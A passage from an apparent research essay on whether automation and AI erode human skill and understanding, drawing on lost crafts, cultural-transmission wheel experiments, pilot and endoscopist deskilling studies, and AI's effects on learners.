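Part of their evidence is that other countries could not simply copy the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of it, but the Soviets did not test their own until 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in 1947 and still needed more than five years, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos during the war. These dates exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge, though, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. Later inventors would also have an advantage over the first ones, because they would know that a bomb was possible, which nobody knew for certain before 1945, and would have better computers and a great deal of published physics.

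MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a ban on testing could erode the designers' skill even if the laboratories stayed open. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992. Its designers still run simulations, but those who have watched a prediction fail in a real test are growing old.

### Concrete without the Romans

Large-scale use of Roman concrete was interrupted for a long time, even though structures made from it and a book describing it survived. Roman builders mixed lime with volcanic ash to make a concrete that hardened even under seawater. They used it for harbours and for the dome of the Pantheon, which has stood for nearly 1,900 years. After the western empire collapsed in the fifth century, builders in western Europe kept using lime mortar but largely gave up concrete on this scale. The main reason was probably that nobody was commissioning huge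 harbours and domes or organising the supply of ash.

The architect Vitruvius described the ingredients of Roman concrete in the first century BC, and scribes copied his book through the Middle Ages, but for many centuries this made little practical difference. In the 1750s the engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar for a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, off the south coast of England, where waves would drench it before it could dry. He tested limes from different places and found that those made from limestone containing clay would set under water. Others built on this work, and in 1824 Joseph Aspdin patented Portland cement, the forerunner of the cement in modern concrete. Engineers had a good substitute for Roman concrete long before anyone could say exactly how the Romans had made it or why it lasted.

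The explanation came much later. Jackson, Mulcahy and colleagues found in 2017 that seawater seeping through Roman harbour concrete had made new minerals grow inside it, which help bind it together. In *Hot mixing* (2023), Seymour, Maragh and colleagues argue that the small white lumps of lime common in Roman concrete were left behind when builders added quicklime, a highly reactive form of lime, directly to the mix, which made it very hot. Many people had put the lumps down to careless mixing. When a crack lets water in, the lumps dissolve and fill the crack with new mineral. The researchers tested this by making concrete the same way, cracking it and running water through it. The cracks sealed within a few weeks, while those in a sample without quicklime stayed open.

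Vitruvius had described a different method, in which builders mix the lime with water before adding the other ingredients. Either he left something out or builders worked differently in practice. A reader who followed his text would have made a different concrete, and the discrepancy became clear only from samples of the original.

Roman concrete is less of a lost marvel than it sounds, partly because we judge it only by the buildings that survived. Modern concrete also often fails because the steel bars inside it rust, and the Romans didn't use any. Still, roughly 1,300 years passed between the fall of the western empire and Smeaton's experiments, even though Vitruvius's treatise was available. For most of that time nobody had both a pressing need for the material and the means to run trials.

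### Which of these losses resemble automation?

Rising seas isolated Tasmania, distance isolated the Inughuit, and the collapse of a state ended the great Roman building projects. Automation neither isolates a society nor destroys its state, and it may make the society richer and better able to pay to recover lost knowledge. Unlike an epidemic, it also doesn't kill the people who know a craft. Its early effects should therefore be milder, because people whose jobs are taken over by a machine can still teach for another few decades if anyone asks them to.

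Automation reduces the number of people who practise a skill and interrupts the practice of those who remain. Henrich's equation gives some idea of how much having fewer learners might matter. Because it uses the logarithm of N, losing half the learners lowers the change in skill per generation by only 0.69β, while losing nine in ten lowers it by 2.3β. If the archery class shrank from 1,000 to 100, its best student should score about 134, which is below the grandmaster's 150, and standards would begin to fall. In the model, however, people learn only by copying each other. Textbooks, good teaching and simulators can all make a skill easier to pass on, which lowers α and therefore the number of learners a craft needs.

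Fogbank is the closest match. Production at Oak Ridge stopped because nobody needed more of the material, not because of a disaster. The workers retired and the existing warheads stayed in service, so the gap in knowledge did no visible harm until someone tried to fill an order. In an automated factory, the gap could stay hidden for longer because the factory would keep filling orders. But engineers who wanted to understand the process again would have a working plant to study, which the Fogbank team did not have.

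These cases do not show how common such losses are. They are well known because something was lost. Researchers rarely write about the many crafts that passed uneventfully from one generation to the next, and they cannot count the skills that vanished without a trace.

These cases do suggest one way automation could be worse than isolation. The Inughuit recovered within a few years because isolation had not harmed the people on Baffin Island, who still built kayaks. But a good machine sells everywhere, and if every country hands it the same job in the same decade, there may be no neighbours who still know how to do the work.

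## Can technology be kept and improved by people who do not understand it?

Bakers leavened bread with yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They preserved and improved the technique, and the lack of an explanation did them little harm. If people have always relied on things they could not explain, a future in which only AI can explain our technology may be less of a change than people fear.

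In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He was defending good notation. A Greek mathematician, he said, would have been astonished to learn that much of the population of western Europe could divide large numbers, which Arabic numerals had made routine. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which a commander should save for the decisive moment. But people who divide by routine can still work out why the routine works, or ask someone who knows. Whitehead's argument therefore supports automating steps more strongly than it supports letting the explanation disappear.

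### Relying on what other people know

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that even experts take most of what they know on trust. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, writes that either only the group knows the result of such a paper, or each author knows it even though trust in colleagues has replaced much of the evidence. Hardwig later called the trustworthiness of colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

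This dependence on other people's knowledge has probably deepened over time because of what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything. They can study for longer or master a narrower part of the field, and those who specialise need colleagues who know the rest. In American patent records, Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age, switching fields less often and working in larger teams. These trends did not depend on AI, and they suggest that modern science would have stopped long ago if everyone had been required to understand their own tools.

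Most people do not notice how much they depend on others. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 devices and phenomena, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain. They overrated themselves less on facts, such as capital cities, and on procedures, such as cooking pasta. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three studies with 607 participants.

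According to *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010), scientists may also have gaps in their own understanding, but science still works because they learn to draw on what others understand. This supports the view that ignorance is normal and harmless. However, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes a related illusion, in which people who admit that they do not understand something still tend to assume that the best experts do. If all the experts on a device retired, its users would probably feel just as confident as before, so the loss could go unnoticed.

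### The wheel experiment

People depend on experts every day, so individuals can do without understanding the technology they use. Some anthropologists argue that whole communities have even improved technologies that none of their members understood. Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don’t understand what they are doing?* (2019) gives the examples of kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon. On this view, people copied whatever worked best and passed on the occasional improvement, and over many generations the technology became better than anyone could have designed.

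Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the idea with 140 university students in Lille. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of twelve positions, so there were 20,736 possible arrangements. The students chose the positions on a computer, and an experimenter set up the real wheel and released it. They worked in chains of five, representing five generations. Everyone after the first person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The researchers paid each student partly according to how well the next person did, to give them a reason to pass on good designs.

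The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. The moment of inertia is how hard it is to make the wheel spin, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The wheel gets a better start if its centre of mass begins high and towards the downhill side. But moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheels are a compromise between the two.

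In the 14 chains where students passed on only their arrangements, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. This cut the time to cover the track from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds, so the chains achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

To measure understanding, the researchers then showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Five pairs differed in their moment of inertia and five in their centre of mass. Someone guessing at random would get 3.3 right on average. The first generation averaged 4.6 and the fifth 4.5. The students had inherited much better wheels without learning to predict which wheels would be fast.

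In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. The theories made no clear difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia, 17 received one about the centre of mass, and only six received one that mentioned both. The other 18 received irrelevant theories. Students who inherited a theory about one property did better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the other, probably because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. Passing on a partly correct explanation can therefore narrow what people notice.

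The experiment does not rule out a small gain in understanding. The estimated change in test score per generation ranged from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25, and a gain of 0.25 per generation would have added a whole point over the chain. The students also did not copy blindly but tended to choose sensible arrangements from the start, which suggests they had useful intuitions about rolling objects that the test may have missed.

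### Later versions of the experiment

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the story behind their 2021 reply, François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon argue that the test was biased because "no difference" was never the right answer. Students who expected the three answers to come up equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and been wrong each time. That would lower scores in every generation, so it does not by itself explain why later generations did no better. But it would make a real improvement harder to detect, especially with only ten questions.

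The Lyon team built a copy of the wheel, wrote a test with 24 questions and no such option, and added a control group who had never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. The researchers credit technical reasoning, by which they mean the ability to work out how physical objects will behave, even without being able to put it into words. They found the same pattern in a later experiment where participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that the designs also became more alike over the generations. This would be expected if participants were reconstructing a good solution from the clues they had, since they could not copy the missing information.

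*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment by a third team, with 90 participants in Gothenburg. The team kept the original ten pairs of wheels but dropped the "no difference" option. The wheels got faster, and test scores rose slightly. The clearest gain was in the written theories, which improved by about 0.4 points out of four per generation until the fourth. They got worse in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but test scores were not related to either. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed, because building wheels is poor practice for comparing pictures of them.

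That may overstate how much the participants understood. Everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement could come from repeating it. And if understanding a wheel includes predicting how changes will affect it, a person who writes a good theory but cannot pick the faster of two wheels understands it only in part. Högberg and colleagues also point out that participants worked through a screen and that some at first failed to notice the real wheel in front of them. A boatbuilder who has handled kayaks since childhood has many more ways of learning why one design is better than another.

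Part of the dispute is about words. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that the Lyon researchers do not clearly separate technical reasoning from other kinds of reasoning, and that their opponents describe copying without saying what happens in the copier's mind. Technical reasoning that people cannot put into words is close to what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The Lyon researchers could therefore be right that people develop a better feel for the wheel, and Derex and colleagues could also be right that few of those people can explain it.

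Each side can accept what the other emphasises. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, agree that people reason in complex ways about tools, but argue that learning everything by reasoning would take each person too much time and energy. Copying saves most of that time and energy. There is good evidence that people can improve a simple device while understanding it poorly, but it is unclear whether their understanding typically stays poor as the device improves.

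### When trial and error is enough

The wheel was unusually easy to improve by trial and error. Students learned within half a minute how well a design had worked, a bad one harmed nobody, and the track never changed. Selecting successful designs works well under these conditions, even when nobody can explain why they succeed. People tend to need understanding when something changes, and the experiment did not test that. No students had to adapt to a steeper track, and the fifth generation did not have to find out why a damaged wheel had slowed down.

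The process for making Fogbank, the warhead material, worked until one ingredient changed. Isaac Newton's explanation of a dice problem had a similar weakness. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. Newton correctly calculated that it was the first. But Shiffrin and colleagues recount that he also gave a verbal explanation that was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Betting on Pepys's original throws would not have revealed the error.

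Engineers often deal with incomplete understanding by testing. Shiffrin and colleagues give the example of aircraft wings. The mathematical models used to design wings predict very well, but some of the scientists who develop them admit they cannot fully explain why the models work. Other experts reply that the equations of fluid flow have long been known. Manufacturers still test new designs in wind tunnels before they trust them. Testing is a sensible way to use a theory that nobody fully understands, but it depends on people who know which conditions to test and can tell when a result looks wrong.

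People can keep and even improve a technology without being able to explain it, as long as they can still try things out and judge the results. Bakers who knew nothing about microbes could tell when their dough had failed to rise and try again with a different batch of yeast. Their success is weaker evidence that people could maintain or improve an automated bakery in which nobody has handled dough for fifty years.

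### Does AI make a difference of kind?

Heidari and Mohseni accept that nobody understands everything. They treat understanding as a matter of degree and ask only whether a practice increases or decreases the scientific community's understanding. A researcher who lets software do her statistics has given up a skill, but statisticians still know how the calculations work, and she still judges whether the answer makes sense. AI could take over both the statisticians' role and hers, which would leave nobody to notice the loss.

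Human experts found to have been careless can also lose a job or a reputation. Current AI systems have no such stake in their answers, although the companies that build them can be held to account. Koskinen argues that scientists can rely on an instrument they do not understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. She argues that nobody can do this for many AI systems, because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to follow.

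The philosophy blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes, however, that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense as AI, and sometimes to themselves. An engineer cannot inspect the brain of the colleague who designed a bridge, and the colleague may not know where the idea came from. But the engineer can still work out from the drawings why the bridge will stand. People could understand a bridge designed by AI in the same way, even if nobody understood the AI.

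It therefore helps to ask separately whether people understand an AI system and whether they understand what it produces. Boge, a philosopher of science, and his colleague Paul Grünke call a process opaque if some relevant parts of it are unknown, essentially opaque if a particular person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can. An airliner's control system is essentially opaque to most passengers, but not to the team that built it. A large AI model may be fundamentally opaque, at least for now, and yet produce a design that any competent engineer can follow. Heidari and Mohseni's argument is strongest where nobody can understand either the system or its product.

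Some philosophers think even this kind of dependence is not new. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies to Koskinen with the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ortmann argues that biologists need good evidence that the system is reliable for the job at hand, and trustworthy researchers who have tested it, but not somebody who understands everything it picked up in training. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge but does not give anyone understanding. They are right, but this does not show that depending on a well-tested system is riskier than depending on an expert. Biologists can still determine a protein's shape in the laboratory and compare it with the prediction. The case that depending on AI is different in kind would be stronger if AI also did the testing and nobody could repeat it.

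Heidari and Mohseni also consider whether AI systems could count as members of the scientific community, which would make the systems' understanding part of the community's. They reply that if only an AI system understands something, and people cannot learn it from the system, that understanding has not been shared with the community. This follows from their view that science exists to serve human ends. Someone who cared only whether the power stations kept running might be content to leave all the understanding to machines, and it would take a different argument to persuade them otherwise.

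People have relied on things that nobody could explain or reproduce before. Bakers used yeast long before anyone understood it in the nineteenth century, and for years nobody could make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. AI could create this situation in far more fields at once, and could also remove the practice of trying and judging that let bakers manage without an explanation. Losing the last specialist is different in kind from shrinking from a thousand to ten, because ten specialists can still train more, whereas newcomers to a field with none have nobody to question or learn from, even if they may one day work it out for themselves. AI makes that final loss easier but not inevitable, since any field can choose to keep a few people who know the work.

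How much the last step matters depends on how people can check the results. People can test a wheel on a track with a stopwatch, so it makes little difference whether a person or a machine chose the weights. A dam may not face the worst flood it was built for until long after its designers have died, so somebody has to judge the design beforehand by reasoning about it. If an AI system has both designed the dam and done the reasoning, the people living below the dam can rely only on the system's record on easier cases.

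## Does relying on automation weaken human skill?

Engineers who automate a chemical plant usually keep a few operators in the control room in case something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this arrangement leaves the operators poorly prepared to take over. They spend their shifts watching, so they get no practice at running the plant, and they have to step in only when it is behaving strangely and is hardest to run.

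Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may handle the plant like a beginner again. An operator in good practice can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and sets the temperature swinging. When the out-of-practice expert takes over in an emergency, he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading means that the plant is failing or that he has misjudged an adjustment. He also lacks the picture of the plant's recent behaviour that operators build up by controlling it. Some operators who still ran plants by hand came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

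Watching an automated system is a poor substitute for operating it. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

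Bainbridge also worried about people who had never learned the skill. Many operators monitoring automated plants at the time had once run plants by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. That spending is hard to justify when a plant has run for years without trouble.

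Her paper is a short argument and does not measure how much skill operators lost. Later researchers have tried to measure the loss by taking the automation away and watching what people do.

### What airline pilots forget

In the best-known study of this kind, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. (The flight director is a display that tells the pilot how to steer.)

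The pilots could still fly by hand. While descending towards the airport, they strayed from their assigned course, speed or altitude somewhat more often by hand than with the autopilot on, but the difference could have been due to chance. In one phase, the climb after an abandoned landing, they did better with less help, missing their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by the flight director and in two of 32 when they flew from the basic instruments.

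The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them had practised recently. Only one pilot made no significant error. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Nearly all of them still knew how to tune the equipment. They went wrong because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

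The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. Twelve followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, and five of those never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed indicator gave a false reading, all but one pilot slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

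Finding and correcting faults is part of understanding a system, so these results suggest that understanding may be more fragile than manual skill. However, Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument failures. Pilots who reported more daydreaming during the flights also made more navigational errors, which fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing. But less capable pilots might also daydream more.

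A 1971 experiment fills part of this gap. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined considerably. Not flying at all is a more severe interruption than supervising an autopilot, but the pattern was the same. Pilots probably lose some of the cognitive skills they don't use, while well-learned manual skills last longer. Casner and colleagues warn that manual skills may not last as well in future pilots if airlines give them less thorough initial training.

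### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The first evidence that AI itself might make experts worse came from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now scan the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

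Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics that installed an AI system in late 2021. After that, the clinics used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI had caused it.

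The study cannot settle whether it did. Choosing the AI days at random allows a fair comparison between examinations with and without AI in the same months, but not between the months before the system arrived and those after. Much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the doctors may have been more hurried. The study adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it had no referral reason for more than a third of them and no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect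 if their early rates had been high by chance.

The examinations that did use AI give another reason to doubt that deskilling explains the results. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of them, compared with 28.4 per cent when they worked without AI before it was introduced. Yet an earlier trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If deskilling is the explanation, the doctors had lost so much skill that they did no better with AI than they used to do alone. If the patients had changed, or the doctors were rushed, detection would have fallen both with and without AI. Such a change seems at least as likely as deskilling, though the gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent is small enough to be chance.

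A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 was better designed to detect lasting harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

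| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, disappears when the analysis adjusts for which of them did the examinations.

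This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a small improvement to a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months' more practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning might have made up for any skill they lost by using the AI. Three of those seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

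The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors were alternating between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might wear off once doctors stop using the system. On that reading, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had become less vigilant. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this idea, in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them.

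But doctors at another hospital also switched between AI and unaided work and did not get worse over a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 examinations there, after the hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. The study covered only one hospital, and as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, the research team included people who had developed the AI system. Still, the two follow-ups make it less likely that using AI for a few months or years does lasting damage to an experienced doctor's ability to spot adenomas.

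Experienced doctors may not rely on AI very much. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because the false alarms distracted them. Those early in their careers found it reassuring and often responded to every alert. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish a general pattern, but if this one holds, the doctors who rely on AI most are still developing their own skills, and studies of experienced doctors would miss most of the problem.

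### Learning with the answer at hand

The largest experiment on beginners, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, which behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version of the same model. Teachers had supplied this version with the correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints rather than answers.

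Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. The textbook group averaged 32 points out of 100 in the exam, so the gap was about five points. Pupils with the tutor version scored 127 per cent higher than the textbook group in practice and about the same in the exam.

The chatbot more likely harmed learning because pupils let it do the work than because it taught them wrong methods. The message they sent it most often was "What is the answer?" It solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but if its errors were the main cause, pupils should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it usually got wrong. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper from the same study, reports that they did only slightly worse on those questions.

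Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version thought it had improved their exam performance, although it had not. Beginners have no memory of being good at a task, so they may be even less likely than experts to realise what they are missing.

The experiment is strong evidence that getting answers from AI can replace practice that pupils needed, but weak evidence of lasting harm. The exam came straight after the practice, and a pupil who had wasted an afternoon could have caught up the next day. The tutor result shows that the harm depends on how people use the technology. That result is still a little disappointing, because pupils with expert hints did much better in practice but learned no more than those with a textbook.

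Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI chat assistant, and the other half had only web searches and documentation. On a 27-point quiz afterwards, the AI group scored about four points lower. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them themselves.

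The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, though the difference could have been chance, so the study doesn't show that AI slows people down. Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions whether the study deserves its reputation as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The study also tested programmers on a single unfamiliar library, after a task that took most of them less than half an hour, and the assistant it used is now well out of date. Programmers can now hand over entire projects to AI, which leaves them with fewer errors to learn from.

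*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* describes six ways participants used the assistant, three of which still led to good learning. Some participants asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Some asked for an explanation along with any code. Others let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. Participants with low scores handed over the whole task, started alone and gradually gave up, or asked the assistant to fix each error as it came up. Each group contained only a handful of people, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

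The same problem affects other studies in which people choose how much help to take. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking for simulated AI help, then alone again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was removed. But people who ask for help may find the puzzles harder to begin with. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them appeared in two major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants. The results fit the idea that AI speeds up learning for people who use it alongside practice and holds back those who use it instead of practice. The programs they submitted online were not enough to distinguish the two groups.

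Few of the many papers on either side can show how AI affects learning. In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52, about 3 per cent, could test cause and effect. In those, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The Turkish experiment is therefore fairly typical of the small body of good evidence.

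Teachers can also hand over their work to AI. FutureEd describes a draft study by some of the same researchers, covering 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. One of the researchers, Alp Sungu, suspects that teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the materials were worse as a result. If he is right, pupils could learn less because of AI they never used themselves.

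### Where beginners get their practice

People learn many trades by doing the simple parts of an expert's job. Experts put up with slow and clumsy beginners partly because they need the help. A machine that does the simple parts removes this reason, even if nobody intends to stop training people.

Matthew Beane, who studies work and technology, saw this happen in operating theatres. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he observed surgical training at five hospitals over two years and interviewed people at 13 more. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees start by holding tissue aside and gradually do more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the surgeon can control all the instruments alone from a console. Trainees mostly watched, and got a few minutes at the controls when the surgeon felt able to allow it. Only a minority became competent. They did so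 by specialising in robotic surgery unusually early, spending long hours with simulators and recordings, and finding opportunities to operate with less supervision than the rules required.

These robots do not operate by themselves, and the experts using them were as skilled as ever, so Beane's study shows that beginners can lose chances to practice without experts losing skill. An observational study cannot establish how much worse the average trainee became, and hospitals have had years since to improve their training. The study does show that the existing way of passing on a skill can stop working while surgery continues as normal.

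AI could do the same to office work by taking over the tasks companies used to give new graduates. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for signs of this in American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

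Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. The economists accounted for changes that affected a whole company, so company-wide cutbacks cannot easily explain the result. However, a company that wants fewer programmers often starts by hiring fewer new ones, with or without AI. Fewer junior jobs also might not reduce skill in the long run, if the people who are hired learn faster or learn different things.

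Open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may use, depends on newcomers in a similar way. Google Summer of Code pays beginners to work on such projects with an experienced mentor. According to *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), generative AI is disrupting this route into the field and making mentors more important. Mentors used to be able to judge a beginner's understanding from their first contribution, but AI makes that much harder.

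Students seem to be reacting too. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science had dropped by more than 12 per cent in a year, based on National Student Clearinghouse data. Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field had lost 18 per cent of their students and graduate programmes 27 per cent, while undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly.

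The enrolment figures cannot show why students chose other subjects, although the headline gives AI as the reason. Computing had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, so some decline might have followed anyway once technology companies slowed their hiring. Enrolment also fell sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000, for reasons unrelated to AI, and later rose to new highs. American graduate programmes in computing depend heavily on students from abroad, who may have stayed away because of visa rules. Some undergraduates may have moved to related subjects such as data science. AI probably put many students off, since the loss of entry-level coding jobs has been widely publicised, but nobody has worked out how many.

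Even if AI caused the whole decline, the number of learners would matter less than what they learn. In Henrich's archery example, losing 18 per cent of the 1,000 novices would lower the best novice's expected score only from about 180 to about 176, still well above the grandmaster's 150. A computing department that shrinks by a fifth can still produce plenty of experts, but even at full size it may produce hardly any if its students never debug a program by themselves.

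### From months to generations

Researchers currently lack good ways to track how AI affects learning even over a few years, let alone a century. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why. Experiments can show whether people learned something, but only for small groups over a short time. AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they don't show what those people could later do without AI. Neither kind of evidence can show whether AI is weakening skills across society.

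More of the right data could exist fairly soon. Airlines already test pilots in simulators, and doctors and engineers take professional exams. If examiners gave the same unaided tests to people who trained before and after AI became common, a widespread decline in skill would show up within a decade. Examiners would need to keep the tests the same for long enough to compare the two groups, and include tasks that the profession no longer does by hand.

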